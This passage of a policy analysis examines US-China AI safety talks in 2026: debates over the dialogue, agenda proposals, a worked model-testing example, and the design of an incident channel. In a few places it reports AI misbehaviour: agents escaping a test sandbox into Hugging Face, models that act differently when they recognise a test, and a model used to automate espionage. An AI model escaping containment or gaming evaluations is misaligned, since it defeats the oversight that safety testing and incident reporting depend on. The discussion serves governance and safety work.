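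Not everyone accepts that the lead is large. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". These comparisons predate Mythos, and people's preferences among chatbot answers are weak evidence of a model's ability to break into a bank's systems. Bessent's claim is stronger for cyber skills than for AI in general. But the overall lead may be only a matter of months, so a long-term dialogue should not depend on it.

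The reasons Chinese officials give in public are of limited help in judging the claim, since a Chinese spokesman would be unlikely to say that his government had agreed to talks because it was losing. Guo spoke of "two leading AI powers" with a duty to work together, which presents China as an equal.

Cold War history suggests that talks don't require one side to have a lead. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and signed the agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up. In both years, each side had reason to fear a mistake. Bessent may have good reasons to want to stay ahead of China, but China's willingness to talk is a weak reason.

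### The argument among Americans

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued for the talks at an Asia Society event in July. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She said that Americans learn through talks where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. She asked whether the United States really wanted to cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them.

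In Chu's view, talks are worth having even if they never lead to an agreement, because the Americans learn something each time. This is a reasonable answer to Sullivan, who said in 2024 that he had no interest in dialogue for its own sake. But if Chinese officials believe that Americans come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know very little.

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told reporters before the summit that the Chinese had treated the Biden-era meetings mainly as a chance "to gather information about the United States". She still favoured engagement because she considered the subject too dangerous to ignore.

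Both sides can use the talks to collect information, so the issue is which has more to lose. American companies probably have more secrets worth taking because they are ahead. On the other hand, while American testers can download and examine a Chinese model without asking anyone, talking with Chinese officials is one of the few ways to learn how Beijing plans to deal with an AI accident.

#### Leakage

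Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator who feared theft of intellectual property, also doubted that China was a trustworthy partner. Singer, the Carnegie analyst who supports narrow talks, would address the fear of theft by deciding beforehand what not to share. The two sides could compare how they organise "red teams", groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. They would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or the specialised biological knowledge they feed into one. Singer also wants American officials to work with the companies, whose engineers know which details are valuable.

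That would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an experienced engineer can learn a lot from another engineer's questions. Still, a conversation about how to organise tests gives away much less than a stolen model would. Blumenthal's objection applies more strongly to joint research, which nobody in the administration was proposing.

#### Delay

Another fear is that talks will slow the United States down or help China catch up. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees the American wish to talk as a chance to extract concessions that would close the gap. He does not oppose a limited dialogue but would combine it with tighter export controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He thinks a larger lead would give Washington room to work out good rules for AI and then press China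 to adopt them.

In a policy paper published during the summit, Anthropic made the related argument that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the controls, but its argument still deserves an answer.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He wrote that technical talks will become harder if Washington publicly describes Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes. This fairly describes how Chinese officials are likely to react, but it does not show that looser controls would make them more careful with their models.

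McGuire's worry is serious only if Washington makes concessions to keep the talks going. Singer supports talks but rejects trading chips for safety promises, so the two positions are compatible. Neither government announced anything in May that required an American company to delay a model. Still, there is a political risk that a president who has worked to build a good relationship with Xi may be reluctant to tighten controls just before the next summit.

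#### False assurance

Talks may also make people feel safer than they are. A government that can point to a dialogue may put less effort into protecting its own power stations, and voters may assume that someone is dealing with the problem. Hart raised a related concern when she warned that the new discussions could remain "largely symbolic". She said she would judge Beijing's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts.

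The two governments' own hacking strengthens this objection. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using the company's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The National Security Agency, a U.S. spy agency, was testing Mythos by the following spring. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, that Xi had responded by raising American ones, and that "what they do, we do too".

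His candour is a good reason to expect little restraint from either government. They could still cooperate against criminals, just as countries that spy on each other can exchange warnings about terrorists. Triolo suggested in the DigiChina forum that Washington consider letting China use models like Mythos defensively, so that Chinese engineers could repair critical systems. That would address Beijing's particular fear, but spies could use the same models to find flaws to exploit, and McGuire seems very unlikely to agree.

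The disagreement does not follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to talks but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration and hoped for "some kind of international agreement", which was more than Bessent had promised.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, set out the official position in an interview with Newsweek published two days before the summit. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), he said it was "only natural" that the two countries should compete in AI, but that they should make it a race to the top and check the brakes before setting off. He also warned against an "iron curtain" in AI and against attempts to fence off technology. So he was asking for both caution about AI and an end to restrictions on China.

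The Party's own publications were similarly mixed. Just before the summit, People's Daily described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and as a challenge the two countries shared. A week earlier, according to Chen, the Party's flagship journal had accused Western countries of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" against Chinese AI.

Chinese scholars do not speak for the government, but their views probably influence what it considers possible. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes an argument close to the American one about miscalculation. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she warns that governments may mistake an AI system's failure for a hostile act, especially as the systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. She recommends communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. She also thinks Washington's language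 about winning a race makes such cooperation harder when both countries need it most.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao told AFP that he expected a wider agenda than in 2024, including the effect of AI on jobs for young people (The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026). That would suit a Chinese government worried about unemployment, but it could also crowd out discussion of extreme risks. Sun thought separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere, a view close to the American position. The Fudan researchers disagreed, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both countries' sincerity in the AI dialogue.

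Cai was willing to exchange a great deal, including reports of safety incidents and methods of testing models, if the exchange was mutual. He argued that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone, and that developing countries must have a say. This position directly opposes Bessent's plan to roll out American values to the world, although Cai may not have been responding to Bessent's interview.

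Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributed much of the difficulty to the governments' different views of AI. Washington tends to treat it as a dangerous technology that it must keep from spreading, while Beijing sees that effort as an attack on a technology as general-purpose as electricity. She still thought the two governments could set up a "no-blame hotline" for suspected AI incidents. Officials could use it to report a problem without admitting fault, which the Chinese side might find easier to accept than a promise to admit fault.

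### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

Chinese interest in loss of control was clearer by the autumn. After researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. It says that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on November 27.

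*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing AI development.

The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It calls for keeping AI under human control at all times, with limits that nobody may cross, and for long-term dialogue on issues such as autonomous weapons. But because rival blocs can agree on little at present, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying trust and so delaying cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

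A sceptical American official could read the essay as a familiar complaint about chips that invokes the danger of extinction for effect and then offers cooperation on the weather. An official who supports talks could reply that Party journals do not print such warnings carelessly, and that Chinese officials who want to discuss loss of control can now cite one. The supporter has the stronger argument that the subject is open for discussion, but nothing in the essay suggests that Beijing would put it first.

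The essay also reports that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries during 2026, and that the damage lasted longer because governments had different rules on when to report a flaw and to whom. An incident channel could help with this problem.

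## Proposals for who should attend and what should be discussed

The May 2026 agreement left open what the new AI dialogue would cover and who would attend. American and Chinese analysts proposed answers over the next five months. Most want the two sides to compare how they test models. They disagree about whether the talks should aim for commitments, how many subjects to include, and how much of the work the U.S. Treasury can handle.

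### An exchange or a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander proposed the most modest design in July, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly and explain how they assess and reduce a few risks. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models openly. Officials could still discuss how to make open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem.

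The Brookings idea of parallel action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes parallel action as modest but vital, and wants talks so that each government can see what the other is doing. In a passage that Jewish World Review quotes, he warns that leaders will otherwise "assume the worst" and suppose that their rival has abandoned safety to win a race.

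Some analysts want more than this. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, hopes for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects from biosecurity to model theft. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports talks but advises Washington to sign nothing, because a binding agreement can hurt the side that honours it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience on October 6 that arms control was the wrong model at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data.

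Lewis's point should settle the matter for the first few rounds. A limit on models' dangerous abilities would mean little now because, unlike with missiles, nobody can yet measure them in a way that both governments accept. But exchanging information alone will work less well once safety becomes expensive. A company that holds back a model for three months of tests may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not, and knowing more about the rival's tests will not win them back. If that happens often, parallel action will not be enough, and the two governments will have to consider the kind of mutual limits McGuire has in mind.

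### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that distrust only partly explains why leaders' promises achieve so little. In both countries, few people have both the knowledge to test frontier models and the authority to give orders, a problem the paper calls the "expertise-authority gap". As a result, when presidents endorse a dialogue, they get "a channel rather than a process", meaning that officials can talk but nobody has the means to carry out what they discuss.

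CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, knows more about evaluating frontier models than any other part of the U.S. government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it test their models, but only voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

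The U.S. government can still act drastically. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, the government restricted foreign access to both models under export control law, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until officials relented. A Chinese delegate would have had trouble finding out that month which U.S. agency decides whether a model is safe to release.

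The table sets out who could do the main jobs, drawing on the Asia Society's account.

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models | CAISI; the Energy Department and its laboratories for nuclear risks; the National Security Agency for hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory; CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry; other institutes |
| Set thresholds | Security agencies working with CAISI, so far only for cyber skills | TC260, a standards committee that works under the Cyberspace Administration |
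| Authorise follow-up | The president, with Bessent managing the talks | Xi, advised by senior Party figures such as Cai Qi; the state planner coordinates ministries |

China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association, which leading scientists and scholars unveiled in February 2025, is a network of institutes. Several members conduct tests, but the association itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the U.S. Entity List since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner.

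The Asia Society's argument explains what might go wrong now better than it explains the Geneva talks. The change of president and the dispute over chips are enough to explain why the second round never took place. But even if relations improved and Trump and Xi agreed to test every advanced model for its ability to help make biological weapons, both countries would have trouble carrying out the agreement. CAISI could ask American companies to cooperate but could not compel them. China's Cyberspace Administration could write a rule, but other bodies would have to design the tests.

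### Whether the Treasury should lead

The Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff at the Treasury to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. But Bessent has the advantage of a mandate from the president, which CAISI lacks. The State Department's arms control bureau would be well suited to talks about strategic stability, but the Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework can handle products that private companies sell.

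In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan assumes that Bessent leads the U.S. side and considers who should represent China. He Lifeng is the obvious counterpart. Sheehan suggests that the Chinese delegation be led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which He Lifeng used to run and which has quietly coordinated AI policy across ministries since 2023. The Cyberspace Administration could head a working group on testing.

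Sheehan finds the same difficulty throughout the Chinese system, where few officials have both real power and experience dealing with foreigners, including Americans. Cai Qi, who was rumoured to be a possible delegate, is the extreme case. He is Xi's chief of staff and chairs the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, so he could get a proposal to Xi quickly, but he could also turn a technical meeting into a political one. MacCarthy and Schonander's answer is to send Americans of suitable rank along with qualified experts from the key agencies.

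The proposals are more compatible than they seem. Bessent and He could open the meetings, settle disputes and report to their presidents, while CAISI, the Energy Department and Chinese testing institutes did the technical work between meetings. The arrangement would fail if the Treasury tried to supply the technical expertise as well. It would also need a way to get input from AI companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests asking for public comments on the agenda, as Washington did for the new U.S.-China Board of Trade.

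### What the two sides could share on each risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways safety cooperation can backfire: it may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared tools. None of these risks necessarily rules out cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them.

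Misuse of AI for hacking is the most urgent subject and probably the hardest. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes that the governments name kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and write voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also warn each other about flaws in software that both countries use. But a detailed list of protected systems could show attackers what a government most wants to protect, and both governments' spies rely on unrepaired flaws. American officials would also remember that Chinese hackers have broken into American infrastructure. The exchange would be working if engineers in both countries repaired shared software sooner after a warning, and outsiders could check this from the dates.

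Biological misuse looks easier, since neither government wants terrorists to have a pathogen. The Asia Society thinks the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may be the most tractable early agenda. It describes a useful U.S. precedent, in which the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic have also built a filter that detects dangerous requests, and other developers are now learning the method behind it. American and Chinese officials could likewise explain how they build and check such filters without disclosing the requests themselves, in line with the limits Singer proposes.

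Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Testers could track progress fairly easily by repeating that evaluation on later Chinese models. More reliable refusals would be good news, but they would not prove that the talks had caused the improvement.

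On loss of control, Sheehan told the October audience at Brookings that the two sides could compare how they test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and discuss how to build "sandboxes", closed computing environments that a model cannot leave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

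A full account of an AI agent's escape from a sandbox would reveal weak points in a company's network and perhaps the abilities of a model it had not released. A shorter account could describe only the type of mistake, such as a sandbox that let agents send messages through a software update service. The exchange would be worthwhile if engineers in the other country could reproduce the mistake in their own sandbox and fix it.

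Brookings' short list of risks omits military use. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposes bringing other nuclear powers into the 2024 pledge about nuclear weapons and working out detailed procedures for assessing risk. Officers could compare, for example, which decisions need a person's approval and what training that person receives. They would be reluctant to explain how quickly the approval comes or what happens if communications fail, since an enemy could exploit that information. Success would be hard to observe in peacetime. Because neither Bessent nor He commands troops, the subject would need a separate group that includes defence officials.

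### A worked example: testing a model before release

Model testing is the only technical subject clearly on the official agenda. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Each delegation would first explain how its own country oversees AI models. The Americans would describe a voluntary system. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, and security agencies use a classified benchmark to measure its hacking ability. The Chinese would explain that companies must assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the Cyberspace Administration.

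American and Chinese participants would soon find that their tests measure different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, collected in April 2024. Both countries wanted testing before release. But a leading Chinese benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while the test under American policy was whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. China's official framework has since added weapons misuse and loss of control, so the gap has probably narrowed.

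A model that repeats a textbook paragraph about a poison might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one, because the user could have found the paragraph in a library. Another model might refuse every question on the Chinese list but help an amateur correct a failed experiment when the request contains no alarming words. The second model is more dangerous, but a test for forbidden content would miss it.

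The delegations might agree to try one test of how much a model helps people with dangerous laboratory work. They would choose a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. Untrained volunteers would attempt it, half with the model and half with only the internet. If 30 of 100 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the difference of 20 percentage points would be an estimate of how much the model helps. The delegations would also have to agree on how much time the volunteers get, whether they use a version of the model without safeguards, and which changes to the model require a new test.

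Each country would then run the test at home. American testers could download the same open model that the Chinese had tested and compare results. OpenAI has published open models too, so Chinese testers could check American results in the same way. If the Americans measured a difference of 20 and the Chinese a difference of 3, the two sides could usefully discuss why at their next meeting.

Bucknall and colleagues rank joint evaluations among the riskier forms of cooperation and shared protocols among the safer ones. This example is mostly of the safer kind, because the delegations share a procedure and never work on a secret model together. It would still reveal something about how skilled each country's testers are, and a company that knew the exact task could train its model to do badly on it. The testers could prevent that by agreeing on the type of task and each keeping their final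 version secret. A test of hacking skills would be harder to share, because the American benchmark is secret and its thresholds could reveal what American hackers can do.

If the exchange is working, the two countries' results for the same model should be closer together after two or three rounds, or the testers should be able to explain why they differ. A Chinese standard that measured practical help, or a change in CAISI's methods after a good Chinese suggestion, would be stronger evidence of success. The exchange would have failed if the delegates were still reading out general principles at the third meeting.

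### How broad the agenda should be

Singer and the Brookings paper call for a short list of serious technical risks. Xiao prefers three groups of risks, covering misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as harm to children and job losses. She suggests that the third may be the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest place to show goodwill. She also admits that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which has left Americans to propose most of the agenda items.

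Few people in either government understand frontier models, so a narrow agenda would save their time for subjects such as sandboxes rather than school policy. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that the subjects on which two countries already agree may not be the most worth discussing. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies and reserve the government talks for national security risks and the spread of dangerous models to non-state actors.

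But a list of only American worries would give Chinese officials little reason to prepare properly. The sensible compromise is to let education and labour officials meet separately on the subjects Xiao raises, and to protect the technical group's time. Kyle Chan of Brookings would also start small, with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. China Daily reported that he hoped the first November meeting would produce a regular schedule and a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. Sun Chenghao made similar suggestions in September and wanted each government to name the departments responsible, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

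### What Track 2 talks have contributed

Private experts had worked on many of these subjects before the governments returned to them. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and it has produced a glossary of AI terms for the two countries. Officials who use one word for both safety and security need such a glossary. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that research cooperation grew during Trump's second term even as cooperation between the governments broke down. In October 2025, while official AI talks were frozen, a Track 2 group on the digital economy recommended that both countries keep discussing AI safety. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) has posted the group's consensus text.

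The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have gone furthest in addressing extreme risks. In a 2024 statement quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They also proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, signed the statement and later helped convene the country's AI safety association. So at least one person with influence in Beijing has already carefully considered the questions American officials want to raise.

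Those ideas may not reach the official delegations. The Asia Society says that U.S. officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. Xiao says that Chinese and American scientists have fewer chances to meet, and that some need assurance that attending a discussion will not cause trouble when they next apply to travel. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. Washington could start by sending CAISI's testers to the next such meeting as observers, without committing itself to anything.

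## The Washington summit of September 2026: a dialogue and an AI incident channel

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, 2026, for trade talks that also covered AI, while analysts were still debating who should attend the AI talks. Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning of AI incidents. By early December the two governments had partly explained the dialogue's purpose but had published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

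### From New York to the White House

The New York meeting was the eighth round of the two governments' economic and trade consultations. Its agenda included AI, tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Bessent said that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI, but had announced no agenda. In New York, Berkowitz reported, Bessent concentrated on a specific request, a channel through which each government could notify the other of serious incidents.

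The request for an alert system suited both presidents. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. He could accept an alert system without changing his mind, because it does not require any company to delay a model or test it for longer. It also does not require Xi to decide whether Chinese companies should keep publishing their strongest models.

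Chinese state media wrote warmly about the New York talks but gave few details. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Global Times reported that the Commerce Ministry counted the AI session as a first dialogue, which explains why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange when they announced the dialogue a few days later.

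On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. They called for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals. At 11:29 that night, Washington time, the White House announced both the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version on Saturday, September 26.

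### Two versions of one agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages of both texts. The passages have the same three sentences in the same order, so officials must have worked from a common draft. The differences are small, but some could matter.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
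| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed this claim to the White House, while Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported the agreement as fact. But the State Council and Xinhua wrote "AI" every time. Perhaps Xi humoured Trump in conversation and Chinese officials ignored the term, or perhaps the White House overstated what Xi had said.

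The two names are harmless in a dialogue, where everyone in the room knows what the Americans mean, but they could cause trouble in an emergency. A Chinese duty officer who received an alert about an "SI incident" might think it involved a machine more intelligent than any human, when the Americans only meant that a chatbot had leaked bank records. Each government can keep its preferred word in public, but the alerts need one agreed term in each language.

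The wording on dates gave Washington a little more room. A November meeting would have satisfied both the White House and Chinese texts, at least on the usual reading of "by", but an October meeting would have satisfied only the White House text.

Both governments' 2026 texts refer to "risks and benefits", whereas the Americans went to Geneva in 2024 to talk about risk and safety. The mention of benefits may only be politeness, and Trump likes to talk about the benefits of AI anyway. But a Chinese delegate who wants to raise access to American chips can now cite the White House to argue that the benefits of AI are on the agenda.

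On September 28, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, a foreign reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether Beijing was changing its position. The reporter said that China had long favoured broad multilateral rules on AI, while the new mechanism seemed closer to the American preference for a limited arrangement on safety and warnings. Guo did not answer directly. According to Xinhua, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue.

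The reporter had a point about the channel, which the United States had proposed, but Beijing gave up nothing at the UN by agreeing to it. Guo also tied the dialogue to a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", and a channel that gives both governments the same duties fits that description rather well.

### What Bessent said it was for

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on November 10, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes ties between the countries. As The Straits Times reported, he gave the dialogue four purposes:

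- to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two countries;
- to compare ways of testing advanced models before release;
- to exchange ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology";
- to let either government alert the other directly to a serious incident.

Testing is a subject for scheduled meetings, where specialists have time to explain their methods. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Since even two American companies did not quite reach an agreement, American and Chinese officials will probably start by describing their methods.

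Bessent was vaguest about human judgement. The phrase covers the military commitment that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen nine days later, but it could also apply to civilian systems. A bank might let an AI agent move small sums and require a person to approve large ones. An electricity company might let an agent recommend switching off a power line but not let it operate the switch. Officials could usefully compare who has the authority to stop an agent, how quickly that person can act, and whether anyone is on duty at night.

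Of the four purposes, only prompt warning needs a standing channel. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish one, a direct line, and Sputnik paraphrased him as saying they were still setting it up.

He also gave a broader reason for the work, saying the two countries should show how they can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". In June he had called a Chinese lead the biggest risk in AI, but by November he was describing China as sharing responsibility for the technology, which is much closer to how Chinese officials describe it. He may simply have been adjusting to his audience, since he was about to fly to China and was speaking to people who want the relationship to work.

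### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the promised exchange happened. On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for only about an hour on November 19. Trump's opening remarks were about Iran, trade and farm purchases.

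In a television interview about the results the next day, Bessent counted the commitment on military AI among the trip's major achievements. In Reuters' account, he did not mention a session of the SI Dialogue or any progress on the incident channel.

The two governments were more forthcoming about trade. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi created in May, held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting on the day of the summit, as Ng reported. It would be odd for the governments to publicise that meeting but keep quiet about an AI session they had both promised in writing.

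Still, officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or by video. Washington might count the presidents' discussion of military AI as the exchange, which would satisfy the wording of both texts. But neither government appears to have named a date, a place or a delegation, so outsiders cannot tell who attended or whether they included any of the technical experts American analysts wanted. If no exchange took place, the governments missed their first deadline two months after setting it.

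On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it is working. A channel can operate without publicity, but engineers at private companies can report an incident only if they know which office receives reports.

### What an incident channel needs

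#### A definition

The governments have to define what counts as an AI incident. According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each country's own models, but open models complicate that approach. If a gang in a third country attacks an American hospital with an altered Chinese model, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the hospital does. A definition based on what happened rather than on who built the model would let either government notify the other of the attack.

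It would also have to settle whether to count incidents that have not yet harmed anyone. Thieves who steal an unreleased model may hurt someone within days. An AI agent that escapes from a test and is caught before it gets far has done no damage, but the other country's engineers would benefit from hearing about it.

#### A threshold

"Serious" is too vague a threshold for deciding which incidents require a notice. The phrase about the risk of war in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was also too vague.

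The International Health Regulations, under which governments report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization, are a better model. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread across borders, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

Washington and Beijing could use a similar test for AI:

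1. Is an AI system acting outside its operator's control, or in the hands of an unknown attacker?
2. Has it reached networks in the other country, or could shared software carry the damage there?
3. Could it kill people or interrupt an essential service?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a state attack?

Two yes answers would require a notice. A yes to the last question might be enough by itself, because the channel is mainly meant to prevent mistaken retaliation.

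#### People on duty

The channel needs someone on duty in each capital at all hours who can read a message and is authorised to pass it on. Bessent's Treasury is a poor choice. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already has staff around the clock, although they would need Chinese translators and an AI specialist on call. In China, the Cyberspace Administration would be a practical choice because it already collects urgent reports from companies, but it is also the country's internet censor, and American officials might hesitate to send it anything about a user.

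The duty officers also need advance permission to act. If an American officer has to reach Bessent before sending a notice, and a Chinese officer has to reach He Lifeng before acknowledging it, the channel will slow down when the two men are busy.

#### A message format

If staff translate a fixed form into both languages in advance, the sender does not have to compose diplomatic prose in an emergency. The form might have numbered boxes for the time, the type of system, the networks affected, whether the system is still running, how sure the sender is, and when the next message will come. An empty box also shows the receiver what the sender does not know or will not disclose.

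#### Authentication

AI can now imitate an official's voice or writing style well, so a call from someone who sounds like Bessent would be very weak evidence that he was speaking. The governments could sign each message digitally, using a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and the receiver can check. Diplomats would exchange the keys in person, much as Washington and Moscow delivered the coding tapes for their hotline through their embassies.

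The equipment should also be separate from the ministries' ordinary networks, because an AI agent that had got into those networks might otherwise read alerts about itself or send alerts of its own. The CATALINK project at Kelly and colleagues' institute aims to build a communications system robust enough for use in a conflict, and some of that work may be useful here.

#### A rule for what follows

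The receiver should acknowledge the notice within minutes and name a technical contact within an hour or two. The sender should promise an update by a fixed time, even if there is nothing new to report, and a final message when the incident is over. Neither government would promise to stop defending its networks in the meantime, but they might agree not to accuse each other publicly until the first update arrives.

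By early December 2026 very little of this was public:

| Element | What the governments have disclosed |
|---|---|
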